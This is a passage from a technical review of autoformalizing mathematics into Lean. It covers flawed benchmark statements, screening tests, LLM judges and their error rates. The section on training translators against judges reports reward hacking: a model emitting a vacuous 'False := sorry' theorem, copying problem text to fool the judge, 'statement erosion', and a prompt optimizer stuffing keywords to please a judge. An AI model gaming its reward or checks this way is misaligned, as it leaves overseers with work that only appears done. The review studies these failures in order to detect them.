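$$(xy+yz+zx)\left(\frac{1}{x(x+2y)}+\frac{1}{y(y+2z)}+\frac{1}{z(z+2x)}\right)\ge 3.$$

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, pointed out that the extra assumption loses no generality, because multiplying all three numbers by the same factor doesn't change the left side. He was right, but nobody in the thread mentioned that the statement is false and so can't be proved. At x = 1, y = z = −1, the product xyz is 1 and the left side is 5/3. The original poster presumably meant positive numbers, but neither the forum text nor the formal statement includes that condition.

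Measurements of translators' accuracy vary widely. *Herald* (2024), which introduces a translation model of the same name, includes a human check of 72 ProofNet translations that an older model had produced and that had passed automatic checks. Of these, 42 were correct, 12 had minor errors and 18 had major ones. Ospanov and colleagues later checked Herald and Kimina on the miniF2F test problems, with up to 128 attempts each, and found 62.7% of Herald's translations and 90.6% of Kimina's correct. An automated judge had passed 97.5% and 98.4%, respectively. When allowed a single attempt, both translators did worse on the corrected wording of the problems, which the team reads as a possible sign that they had seen miniF2F in training.

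The auditors of miniF2F and ProofNet read every statement and counted every simplification, whereas the Lean Workbook team checked a sample and accepted statements that contain the answer. These figures therefore don't show that people translate more accurately than machines.

In the broadest audit so far, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checking programs over 10,318 problems from 13 versions of five benchmarks, some hand-written and some machine-translated. The programs raised 4,833 warnings, mostly about divisions, subtractions and roots that might go outside their normal range. Only 398 came with a proof that something was wrong, and half of those were axioms declared in a single benchmark, ProverBench. Since the versions overlap and many warnings are harmless, neither number gives an error rate. Such programs can also miss many mistakes. They certified 5 defects in ProofNet's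 371 statements, while the people who corrected that benchmark found mistakes in 118.

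## Screening out contradictory, false and trivial statements

The mistyped f in the 2022 curriculum makes the statement vacuous, because its assumptions contradict each other. Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, a thread on the Lean chat server, pointed out the typo on the day OpenAI announced the work. Stanislas Polu replied that the statement was "much easier than the original one" and that the proof remained valid for it. A program can detect the contradiction without the original problem by replacing the conclusion with `False`, which follows only from contradictory assumptions, and asking a prover to prove the new statement. Here is the test on a shortened version, without the assumption about g.

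```
theorem contradiction_test (a b : ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ x, f x = a * x + b)
    (h₁ : ∀ x, f x = b * x + a)
    (h₂ : a ≠ b) : False := by
  apply h₂
  linarith [h₀ 0, h₁ 0]
```

The tactic `linarith`, which does linear arithmetic, combines the two formulas for f(0) into a = b.

Three other tests also need nothing but the formal statement. The table lists all four in a sensible order for running them.

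| Test | What a hit proves | What may be true without a hit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile with `sorry` as the proof | Lean can read the statement | The statement may only need a small repair | One run of Lean |
| Prove `False` from the assumptions | The statement is vacuous | The contradiction may be too hard to find | A proof search |
| Prove the negation | The statement is false | It may be false but hard to refute | Another proof search |
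| Try stock tactics | The statement is true and easy for Lean | It may have some other trivial proof | A few runs of Lean |

When any of the last three tests flags a statement, it produces a proof that the kernel can check. Finding no such proof is much weaker evidence, because the result depends on the prover and its time limit. A stronger model may find a contradiction that an earlier one missed, so the tests are worth repeating as the prover improves.

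### Compiling and looking for contradictions

*Goedel-Prover* (2025) used two translation models and tested whether each translation compiled and matched the original problem. Of 928,000 problems, 760,000 had a valid translation from both models and 123,000 from only one, which leaves about 45,000 with none.

Compiling alone is a low bar. *Mathesis* (2025) reports that its own autoformalizer and Kimina's both produced statements whose conclusion was simply `True`. *Lean-GAP* therefore searches the generated files for eleven suspicious patterns, mostly with simple text matching. One of them is a yes-or-no question with the answer left as a parameter:

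```
(answer : Prop) : M ∈ B ↔ answer
```

This statement is false, because a theorem has to hold for every value of its parameters, and `answer` could be the opposite of M ∈ B. *Lean-GAP* classes it as vacuously true, on the grounds that one can choose `answer` to be the claim M ∈ B itself. The pattern is still worth flagging, and a negation test would catch it too.

*DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the search for a proof of `False` and called it "hypothesis rejection". One of the model's translations assumed that z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1 for every complex number z, which is false for z = 1.

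Their version of the test replaces everything after the colon that introduces the conclusion, so it overlooks assumptions that the translator wrote as part of the conclusion. The paper's appendix contains such a case, printed as a success. The problem defines f(x) = x³ − ax − 1, and the formal conclusion reads

```
(∀ x, f x ≤ 0 → x ∈ Set.Iio (-1) ∪ Set.Ioi 1) → a = 3
```

In words, if f(x) ≤ 0 only when x is below −1 or above 1, then a = 3. But f(0) = −1 whatever a is, so the condition never holds, and a = 4 would be just as provable. Replacing this whole line with `False` leaves only the definition of f as an assumption. That definition is consistent, so the test misses the flaw. Moving every "if" part in front of the colon before running the test fixes this. Comparing the statement with the original problem would not have helped, since the original has the same flaw.

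A full search for a contradiction in every statement takes a lot of compute. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) instead checks a statement after it has been proved. The check replaces the goal with an opaque proposition, about which Lean has no information, and compiles the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never used the goal, most likely because it derived a contradiction from the assumptions. This takes one more run of Lean and no search, but it can miss a proof that rewrites the goal before reaching the contradiction, because that proof no longer compiles.

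Mei and Douglas's main example is a translated theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z) in the first quadrant of the complex plane. The source lists the zeros in order of increasing absolute value, but the translation assumed a list in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, because there are zeros with real parts as close to 0 as one likes and none can come first. All six model-based methods in the comparison accepted the translation, and only the new check flagged it. The example is not an independent test of the check, since Mei and Douglas built the check in response to it.

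### Proving the negation

There are two ways to negate a statement, and they do different work. Take the false claim that n < n² for every natural number n. A program can negate the whole claim,

```
theorem refutation : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, n < n^2 := by
  intro h
  simpa using h 0
```

and n = 0 settles it. Or it can keep the variable in place and negate only the conclusion, which gives `(n : ℕ) : ¬ n < n^2`. This says that n < n² fails for every n, and it is false too, because 2 < 4.

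*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translations of mathematical reasoning, negates the whole statement. It gives DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B two attempts at the statement and two at its negation, and records the result as proved, refuted or inconclusive. Xin and colleagues describe keeping the assumptions and negating only the conclusion. With this form, a claim that holds in some cases and fails in others can be neither proved nor disproved, while a claim with contradictory assumptions can be both. Xin and colleagues write that a proof of either side conclusively shows the other to be unprovable, but this is true only when the assumptions are consistent, which is a good reason to check for contradictions first.

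One of the paper's own corrections is an example of this gap. A translated problem assumed that the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, b, c), (1, 4, 9) and (3, 1, 2) equals the same number D for all non-zero a, b and c, and asked for a proof that D² = 154. The model correctly found the assumption contradictory. The corrected version takes a, b and c as given and defines D as the determinant of the matrix. The assumptions are now consistent, but the statement is false, because at a = b = c = 1 the determinant is 13 and D² is 169. Since other values do give D² = 154, negating only the conclusion would not expose the error, but negating the whole statement would.

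*FormalMATH* (2025) reports that this kind of test removed 1.6% of the benchmark's statements. Two of the faulty problems described earlier got through. The claim about the sets M and N is false, and a better prover could have refuted it. The divisor-sum problem with 0 = 1 among its assumptions is vacuously true, so no prover could refute it.

A counterexample is often easier to find by calculation. Mei and Douglas evaluate statements numerically at sample points, where the functions allow it. On a set of graduate-level problems, this check flagged 76 statements. The dataset's labels already marked 35 as incorrect, and expert review found real defects in the other 41. One concerned functions f that are holomorphic on and slightly beyond the closed unit disk, with f(0) ≠ 0. According to the problem, the degree-m Taylor polynomial of f at 0, divided by f(0), differs from 1 by at most $C|z|^{m+1}$,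 with one constant C for all m and all |z| ≤ 1. For f(z) = e^z and m = 1, the polynomial is 1 + z, so the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails for small nonzero z. The error was in the source problem, which had been translated faithfully. Numerical evidence isn't a proof, though, and on a set of research-level statements, 4 of the 12 numerical flags were false alarms because the checker had matched Lean's definitions to the wrong numerical ones.

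*Maestro* (2026), a system that coordinates several proof agents, accepts a claim that a statement is false only with a formal certificate. When an agent reports that its target is false, the system tries in parallel to prove the negation and to build a countermodel, an example that satisfies every assumption but violates the conclusion. Either one must compile against the original assumptions. A countermodel also shows that the assumptions are consistent, which a failed search for a proof of `False` cannot do.

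Asking a model for its opinion takes less compute. *MathlibLemma* (2026), which generates candidate lemmas for mathlib, has a language model discard those it considers false before any proof search. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library of statistical learning theory built with AI agents, three false statements passed several rounds of the AI's review of its own work, which suggests not relying on such judgments. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and proposing ever more drastic restructuring until a human constructed counterexamples. The team now recommends treating a persistent `sorry` as a reason to recheck the statement.

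### Trying stock tactics

Lean has general-purpose tactics, such as `simp`, `decide`, `norm_num` and `aesop`, that often finish an easy proof on their own. Before a model attempts a proof, a program can quickly use these tactics to try to prove the statement, prove its negation, or derive `False` from its hypotheses.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), a paper on recognizing new theorems automatically, tried such tactics on 24 statements. They closed six, including 2 + 2 = 4, n ≤ n + 1 and the claim that a sum of four even numbers is even. They did not close "n is even if and only if 2 divides n", which is already a lemma in mathlib, so a statement can survive this test and still have a one-line proof. The result also depends on the wording. In earlier runs, the tactic `tauto` closed the claim that a connected graph without cycles is a tree, because the formal statement spelled out the definition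 of a tree as those two properties.

A hit may still be a faithful translation, since some problems really are easy. Mei and Douglas combine this test with their opaque-goal check, and the combination flagged 39 statements across three outside datasets, 21 of them false alarms. Such false alarms hardly matter in a training loop, where dropping a faithful but trivial exercise does little harm, but dropping one from a benchmark makes the benchmark harder.

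*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) keeps such statements but samples them less often. Like AlphaProof, it gives less weight to theorems that its prover always or never proves. It adds a rule that gives less weight to any theorem with a known one-tactic proof. Kripner and Straka justify this rule by noting that no shorter proof remains to be found, but it also limits how often the model practises on statements that are trivial by mistake.

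Screens that try one tactic at a time can miss proofs that need two. Another translation in the DeepSeek-Prover appendix, about binomial coefficients, has this form:

```
∃ k, f k = (n - 1) * n / 2 →
  (∃ m, F m = (n - 1) * n / 2 → m = k)
```

Choosing m = k makes the last part true whatever f and F are, so the theorem has nothing to do with binomial coefficients. The printed proof calls `simp` and then `aesop`. Xin and colleagues describe the translation as "semantically faithful and effective".

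### The DeepSeek-Prover pipeline

DeepSeek-Prover is an older but well-documented example of a loop built around these tests. Xin and colleagues collected 869,659 problems from online exercises, exams and competitions, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate them. The same model graded each formal statement from "excellent" to "poor". They dropped anything rated "fair" or "poor", then applied hypothesis rejection. This left 712,073 statements, about 82% of the number of original problems. They do not report how many statements each filter removed.

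They report that at least 20% of the statements were still incorrect after quality filtering, which would be over 140,000. To avoid wasting attempts on them, the model searched for a proof and a disproof simultaneously and stopped when it found either. All verified proofs, including those of negations, went into the training data. The improved model then repeated the process, including translation. Over four further rounds, its success rate on the miniF2F test problems rose from 34.0% to 46.3%, and the final dataset contained about 8 million proofs.

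Searching for both a proof and a disproof can take more computation than searching for a proof alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each search may make up to 100 attempts and that a successful one takes 10. A true statement then takes 20 attempts instead of 10, because the search for a disproof runs alongside. A false one takes 20 instead of 100, and one that neither search can settle takes 200 instead of 100. The method saves computing time when the model can refute a good share of the false statements quickly, and wastes it when most statements are too hard to prove or disprove.

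Xin and colleagues ran an ablation on the grading but not on the two logical screens. They trained one model on proofs of highly graded statements and another on the same amount of data from statements graded "fair" or "poor". With 128 attempts per problem, the first proved 42.6% of the 244 miniF2F test problems and the second 38.1%, a difference of 11 problems. The grading prompt includes criteria such as "relevance to current research" and "interdisciplinary potential", which are odd for school competition problems, but not whether the translation is right. The ablation therefore gives little evidence of how much harm wrong statements do. The low-graded data was still useful, since a model trained on mathlib's proofs, a smaller dataset, reached only 31.2%.

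### AlphaProof's tolerance for bad translations

Google DeepMind made disproof part of AlphaProof's task. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a fine-tuned Gemini model translated about one million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained by proving or disproving millions of statements. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, reports that the version the team published in *Nature* in November 2025 used 80 million formal statements, with several different translations of each problem, or about 80 per problem on average.

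According to *DeepMind's latest*, an Ars Technica article (Krywko, 2025), AlphaProof received a reward for each statement it proved or disproved and a small penalty for each step of reasoning. Thomas Hubert, the AlphaProof paper's lead author, told Krywko that there are "many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations". Krywko writes that finding out that a poor translation was wrong was itself useful practice for the system.

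For the hardest olympiad problems, AlphaProof even generated large numbers of variations, some only loosely related to the original, and trained on proving or disproving them. Approximate translations were good enough for practice, but people translated the olympiad problems themselves by hand because solving a mistranslated problem would not have counted toward a medal.

### Is a wrong translation still a valid exercise?

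The argument for tolerating mistranslated problems is that they are still mathematical statements, and Lean checks their proofs as strictly as any others. If a statement is false, the model can learn to refute it. Xin and colleagues similarly describe their negated statements as a form of data augmentation that is useful even when the translation was wrong. Strict filtering would also remove some of the variety that more translations provide.

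This argument works well for statements that are provable but different from the original. It works for false ones only if the loop rewards disproof, as AlphaProof's does. Even then, the model may learn little more than to try boundary values such as 0 early, because many mistranslations fail there. That habit is useful, but a model doesn't need a million examples to learn it.

The argument is weakest for vacuous and trivial statements. *OProver* (2026) describes a more recent corpus of about 1.5 million statements and 5 million proofs, which retains only proofs that Lean has verified. This rule keeps false statements out of the proof data even without a negation test, but vacuous and trivial statements pass it more easily than genuine problems do. A penalty for each step of reasoning probably makes this worse, because a two-step proof that derives a contradiction from the hypotheses receives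 a higher reward than a genuine ten-step proof of the same statement.

AlphaProof's silver-medal score shows that a self-training loop can succeed despite many approximate translations. To find out whether the bad translations helped, someone would have to compare AlphaProof with the same system trained on a cleaner set. Until such a comparison is published, the sensible policy for training is to remove vacuous and trivial statements, which takes little effort, to reward disproofs, and to worry less about the rest.

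### What the screens cannot remove

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a translator produces 10,000 statements that compile. Of these, 400 are vacuous, 600 are false, 1,000 are provable but do not match the original problem, and 8,000 are correct translations. The screens catch 80% of the vacuous statements and half of the false ones, and reject nothing else.

| Group | Before screening | Removed | Left |
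|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Vacuous | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| False | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Provable but wrong | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 620 | 9,380 |

The share of flawed statements falls from 20% to 14.7% (1,380 of 9,380). A better prover would find more contradictions and counterexamples, but even a perfect one would leave 1,000 flawed statements out of 9,000, or 11.1%.

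These checks cannot single out the 1,000 statements, because they all compile, have consistent assumptions, and are true. Consistent assumptions rule out a proof of `False`, and a true statement has no proof of its negation. Stock tactics might prove a few of the easy ones, but they would also prove equally easy correct statements.

The formal statement of the competition problem with the answer 112 is that a certain expression is at most 112. This is a faithful translation of "show that the expression is at most 112", but not of "find its largest value". A screen that checks only the formal statement gives the same result for both, so it must be wrong about one of them.

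## Testing whether a statement means what the problem meant

A person or a program can catch a true statement that answers the wrong question only by comparing it with the original problem. The earliest automatic methods compared only wording. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. *SemantEq* (2026), which reviews these methods, notes that BLEU penalizes valid rephrasings and did not track experts' judgments. Many of the errors described earlier would also barely change the score, since a missing `0 < n` is only a few characters long.

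### Language models as judges

Most pipelines now ask a language model whether the formal statement matches the original problem. *Goedel-Prover* gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both versions and asked whether the Lean translation was appropriate, telling it to check that every assumption, condition and goal was present. *Goedel-Prover* collected four verdicts on each statement and kept the statement if at least two were favourable. If, hypothetically, each verdict on a wrong statement independently had a 30% chance of being favourable, the statement would pass 35% of the time. Requiring at least three favourable verdicts would reduce that to 8%.

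The team also generated eight candidates per problem with each of its two translators. The first translator produced a translation that compiled and passed the judge for 46% of problems with one candidate and 82% with eight. The second went from 76% to 96%. Some of this gain must come from giving wrong translations more chances to pass.

One of the team's own examples shows what a reader can miss. The problem says that x and log₁₀ x are real numbers with log₁₀ x < 0, and asks for a proof that 0 < x < 1. One translator wrote:

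```
theorem lwb_style_example2 (x a : ℝ)
    (h₀ : Real.logb 10 x = a) (h₁ : a < 0) : 0 < x ∧ x < 1
```

The prover failed on this version in all 16 attempts but proved the other translator's version five times. This version is false, although the team calls both translations reasonable and attributes the difference to style. Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number x as the logarithm of |x|, so x = −1/2 satisfies both assumptions but not the conclusion. In ordinary mathematics, saying that log₁₀ x is real implies that x is positive, and the translation lost that condition. Anyone who reads `Real.logb` as the ordinary logarithm will miss the error.

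Some judges check the statement piece by piece. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* uses this approach, following LeanScorer, a judge from the *Mathesis* team. The model lists the problem's conditions and conclusions, then grades each item as consistent, slightly inconsistent or seriously inconsistent with the Lean code. It also looks for missing or added conditions. If there is a serious inconsistency, the judge rejects the translation as unfaithful. Otherwise it combines the grades into a score, which must be at least 0.6. The judge runs three times, and the majority verdict decides. Checking each item makes a dropped condition harder to overlook, but the model still has to interpret each Lean expression correctly.

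Back-translation removes the need to compare prose with code directly. For *FormalMATH*, several general-purpose models, including o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each translated the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compared the result with the original problem. A statement was kept only if every model found a match. Of all the Lean statements, 92.4% compiled and 32.7% remained after this step.

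Back-translation can miss errors because the model may translate what the author probably meant instead of what the formal statement means. If it describes `(a*b*c)^(1/3)` as a cube root, comparing the translation with the original problem won't reveal the error. *SemantEq* cites Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), who found a large disagreement between a back-translation judge and manual review on miniF2F.

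*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) also translates the back-translation into formal language again and has a solver test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. In experiments on written rules, not Lean mathematics, the rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. A language model measured the drift, so the result shows only that two automatic methods agree. The test would also miss a misreading that occurs in both translations into formal language.

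A model can also be trained specifically to score how well a formal statement matches the original problem. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes one such method, FormalAlign (Lu et al., 2025), as combining the model's certainty about the text with the similarity between its internal representations of the two statements. Training such a model requires examples of matching and mismatched pairs. A mistake that translators make routinely may score well because the model assigns it a high probability.

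The FormalMATH team had 12 experts, whom it describes as International Mathematical Olympiad medalist level, compare the statements that passed the automatic checks with the original problems. The experts rejected 28% of them, all of which had passed a unanimous vote of the models. The review took 22 days and cost $6.89 per statement. The experts also missed the errors in the problems about divisor sums and the sets M and N. Both errors depend on Lean's conventions for natural numbers, which someone skilled at olympiad problems may not know.

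### How often the judges are wrong

Researchers test a judge on problems paired with formal statements, each pair already labelled correct or incorrect. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used 250 correct pairs and 250 incorrect ones. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 859 items built from miniF2F and ProofNet and labelled by experts. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treated the benchmarks' own formal statements as correct and used a model to create incorrect ones by adding, removing or altering conditions and conclusions.

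*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent study. It uses 227 statements from four university textbooks and accepts a translation if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. Three reviewers who did not know the verdicts labelled Aristotle's translations of a random sample.

| Study | Judge | Wrong statements accepted | Right statements rejected |
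|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 4% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 37% | 3% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5 | about 18% | 17% |
| Huang and colleagues, ProofNet | DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% |
| Zhang and colleagues, compiling translations | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 6 | 3 of 47 |

Chen and colleagues publish accuracy, precision and recall, from which the rates of wrong acceptance can be calculated. Their best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on 85.8% of items. It accepted nearly all the correct items, but also over a third of the incorrect ones. For a filter on training data, the rate of wrong acceptance matters more.

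The same Gemini model looks twice as strict in the CriticLean test, partly because 50 of the 250 incorrect pairs there do not compile and come with the compiler's error message. If Gemini caught all 50, it accepted 43 of the 200 wrong statements that do compile, or 21.5%. The deliberate alterations that Huang and colleagues used are probably easier to spot than unintentional mistakes. Their finding that 23% of correct statements were rejected is also hard to interpret, because about a third of ProofNet's statements are faulty, and a good judge should reject those.

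Zhang and colleagues' rule agreed with the human majority on 54 of 59 translations, compared with 45 for LeanScorer. Six of the 59 did not compile, so those cases needed no judge. Only six of the others were wrong, which is far too few to estimate how often the rule accepts a wrong translation. It accepted two of them. A larger audit of the team's own translation agent is more informative. The agent's output compiled for 198 statements, and the rule accepted 131. An expert checked 70 of the accepted translations and found three wrong, which suggests about six among all 131. Reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations were wrong. The rule therefore accepted roughly one in ten of the wrong translations.

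The damage such a judge does depends on how accurate the translator is. In the CriticLean test, Gemini accepted 17% of wrong statements and 96% of right ones. At those rates, about 15% of the accepted statements are wrong if half of the translator's output is right, and about 62% are wrong if only a tenth is right, as might happen on hard problems. Retrying until the judge accepts a statement doesn't change these proportions, but it does put more of the hard problems into the data. Huang and colleagues calculate that, if verdicts are independent, a judge that rejects 80% of wrong ProofNet translations would reject eight wrong attempts in a row only 16% of the time.

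Peng and colleagues' pipeline tries up to 200 times to translate each problem. In a test on 50 problems, human reviewers found 38% of translations correct when the translator made a single attempt, 54% when it retried until the output compiled, and 84% when it also retried until the team's trained judge accepted the output. But accuracy ranged from 69% to 100% across the sources of the team's dataset, and was 73% for the forum problems that make up 70% of the data. By the same standard, reviewers found 84% of a sample from the older Lean Workbook correct.

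When translators improve, an older judge can reject good translations. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 83% of the statements for each model, compared with 21% for its own one-shot translations. Reviewers classified only four of the 54 rejected translations as translation errors. In the rest, either GPT-5.2 had misjudged the translation or the textbook's wording was at fault. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, but the team had first checked the review method against human labels. If an older judge were used as a filter, most of the translations it discarded from these models would therefore be good. The review covered only rejections, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 accepted wrong translations.

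These tests mostly use competition and undergraduate problems. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier work did not measure whether judges can assess definitions, and introduces a test set of 200 graduate-level statements and definitions.

### Comparing with a trusted formal statement

If someone has already written a correct formal statement of the problem, Lean can help compare a candidate statement with it. The standard method is BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence). *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the strictest version. Lean assumes the reference statement, with `sorry` as its proof, and the tactic `exact?` searches for a proof of the candidate that uses the reference. Then the two statements swap roles. Here is the first half for the square-root bound discussed earlier.

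```
theorem reference (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y)
    (h : x + y = 2) : Real.sqrt (x * y) ≤ 1 := sorry

theorem candidate (a b : ℝ) (ha : a ≥ 0) (hb : b ≥ 0)
    (h : a + b = 2) : Real.sqrt (a * b) ≤ 1 := by
  exact reference a b ha hb h
```

The last line is the kind of proof that `exact?` looks for. The faulty translation with `(x * y)^(1/2)` amounts to 1 ≤ 1. It would fail the test because the square-root bound does not follow from that in one step.

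BEq uses a weak proof search because the much stronger provers available would ruin the test. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, since each can be proved without help from the other. A prover that could prove both 2 + 2 = 4 and Fermat's Last Theorem could therefore certify them as equivalent. BEq avoids this by limiting the tactics and requiring each proof to use the other statement.

But BEq rejects many correct translations. If the candidate assumed b + a = 2 instead of a + b = 2, `exact?` would probably fail. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports that BEq accepted only 8 of 49 correct ProofNet translations and none of 44 wrong ones. On miniF2F, it accepted 57 of 122 correct translations and one of 83 wrong ones. GTED measures how many edits turn one statement's syntax tree into the other's. On miniF2F, it accepted 71 correct translations and nine wrong ones. *Reliable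 Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* reports that BEq+, a variant that tries more proof strategies, raised the share of correct translations accepted from 30.9% to 48.3%.

Most problems in a training set have no reference. Wu and colleagues get around this by generating 16 translations of a problem, grouping those that BEq certifies as equivalent, and picking one from the largest group. For the Kimina translator, this raised accuracy on part of FormalMATH from 35.1% to 45.9%. Voting removes occasional errors but not those a translator makes regularly. For example, if a translator usually writes cube roots with the exponent `(1/3)`, the largest group will contain that mistake.

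References can be wrong too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of program specifications written in Lean, found 21 problems whose reference specification was based on a misinterpretation of the task. A candidate equivalent to one of those references would pass the comparison with the same error.

### Training the translator against a judge

Reinforcement learning can improve translators as well as provers. *Mathesis* describes what its team believes is the first Lean translator trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training rewards translations for being valid Lean and for matching the problem. When a language model judges the match, this adds a second feedback loop before the prover's. The translator is rewarded for a wrong statement whenever the judge accepts it, so training may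 teach it to make errors the judge misses.

Huang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, show how quickly a translator exploits an incomplete reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 859 problems without reference translations, giving a reward of 1 if the output compiled and DeepSeek-V3 judged it consistent with the problem. When they removed the judge, the model learned to write

```
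theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

which compiles every time and translates nothing. When they removed the compiler instead, it copied the wording of the problem into its answer. The judge accepted 75% of those outputs, and almost none compiled.

With both checks in place, scores improved, but the example that the paper prints is not reassuring. The problem asks for a proof that a holomorphic function f is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The translation expresses the second condition as

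```
∀ z w, f z = f w → Im (f z) = Im (f w)
```

This is true of every function, since equal numbers have equal imaginary parts. Another assumption is that every set of complex numbers is open, which is false for a single point, so the whole statement is vacuous. Huang and colleagues list the statement among "typical cases" without commenting on either flaw.

They also made the most direct measurement so far of whether training a translator against a judge makes the judge wrongly accept more of its translations. They reviewed 100 samples by hand from their trained translator and 100 from RAutoformalizer, an existing translator that they had not trained this way. The judge accepted 50.4% of the trained model's compiling translations and the human reviewers accepted 38.8%, compared with 37.4% and 25.0% for RAutoformalizer. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high in both cases,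 and the team concludes that there is no evidence of reward hacking.

That conclusion is fair, but the evidence for it is weak. The judge in this comparison was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while DeepSeek-V3 supplied the reward for most of the training. A translator could have learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3's errors without causing Qwen to make more of its own. Each figure from the human evaluation is also based on only 100 samples, so it is uncertain by up to 10 points either way, enough to hide a moderate effect.

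Chen and colleagues' ReForm gives mixed evidence. The model writes a statement, criticizes it and revises it in one output. CriticLean-14B, one of the judges Peng and colleagues trained, determines whether the final statement earns a reward, and a version of Qwen3-235B rewards accurate criticism along the way. The same two models then grade the results. The paper calls CriticLean an independent judge in that comparison, although CriticLean had supplied the main training reward.

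If ReForm had learned to exploit CriticLean's errors, CriticLean should give it inflated scores relative to Qwen's. For the 8-billion-parameter model, CriticLean's average is 6.0 points higher than Qwen's, compared with 2.8 points higher for a Goedel translator of the same size. At 32 billion parameters, the difference is smaller for ReForm (0.5 points) than for Goedel (6.4). Human reviewers found 86.1% of the smaller ReForm model's miniF2F translations correct, while CriticLean accepted 92.2%. On ProofNet, both figures were 69.4%. Without a human check of the same model before reinforcement learning, we can't tell from these numbers whether training widened the gap between CriticLean and the human reviewers.

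A proper test would have experts label one translator's output before and after training, then compare their labels with the verdicts of the judge that supplied the reward. No such study seems to have been published.

*AIProver* (2026) describes a loop that improves the instructions and tools around a translation agent. An audit found files that redefined the objects in a theorem until the claim reduced to an existing mathlib lemma, a problem the team calls statement erosion. The system now raises a warning when more outputs compile but the number of solved problems doesn't rise, or when statements become shorter and their proofs easier.

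Training may also cause a subtler problem than cheating, in which a translator corrects errors it should preserve. *FaithformBench* gave translators steps of mathematical reasoning, some of them invalid, and tested whether the invalid ones stayed unprovable in Lean. Goedel's translator was the best overall but turned invalid steps into provable statements most often. The team suspects this is a side effect of training and notes that it may even help in theorem proving.

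In a different field, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that rewrote prompts to satisfy an LLM judge. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the optimizer wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The judge had agreed with human labels on 80% of the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the full set.

Changing the reward can block some of these routes. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for programs, gives no reward for vacuous ones, because otherwise a model may learn to produce them instead of serious attempts that fail verification. Wu and colleagues replaced the judge with BEq, which requires a proof of equivalence, so persuasive wording doesn't help. But BEq works only for problems with a trusted reference, and it favours translations phrased like that reference.

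### Why proof cannot close the gap

Proofs relate formal statements to each other, so no proof can show that a Lean theorem means the same thing as a textbook problem written in ordinary language. We could write a second formal version and prove the two equivalent, but we would still have to check whether the second version is faithful to the problem.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read its proof, discuss it and use the result. They doubted that anyone would do this for the long, tedious proofs that programs are correct. They also observed that the requirements for a program start out informal, so the step from the requirements to something formal must be informal too. The second point applies directly to autoformalization. The first applies less well, because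 a kernel can check a long proof that nobody wants to read.

Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can establish facts about a program as an abstract object, but not how a physical machine will behave when it runs the program. He was writing about hardware, but the same argument applies to whether a formal statement matches the original problem, because the problem, like the machine, lies outside the formal system.

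Sometimes the intended meaning isn't definite. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) includes test items for which the source leaves the interpretation open, and the right response is to recognize this. Pairs of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of cases. In one case, a textbook described a map as an injective homomorphism. The Lean statement asserted only that the map is injective, but in mathlib its type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Two reviewers called the translation unfaithful and one accepted it.

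People can test a definition by trying to prove consequences they expect from it. Such a test would expose the faulty assumption about minimal periods. The alternating word 0101… should have minimal period 2, but an attempt to prove that it satisfies the formal assumption would fail at the period 0. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) bases a measure of faithfulness on provable consequences, and notes that formal libraries often contain handwritten lemmas showing that two definitions agree. Like software tests, such checks can expose a wrong definition but cannot prove one right, and somebody still has to decide informally which consequences to expect.

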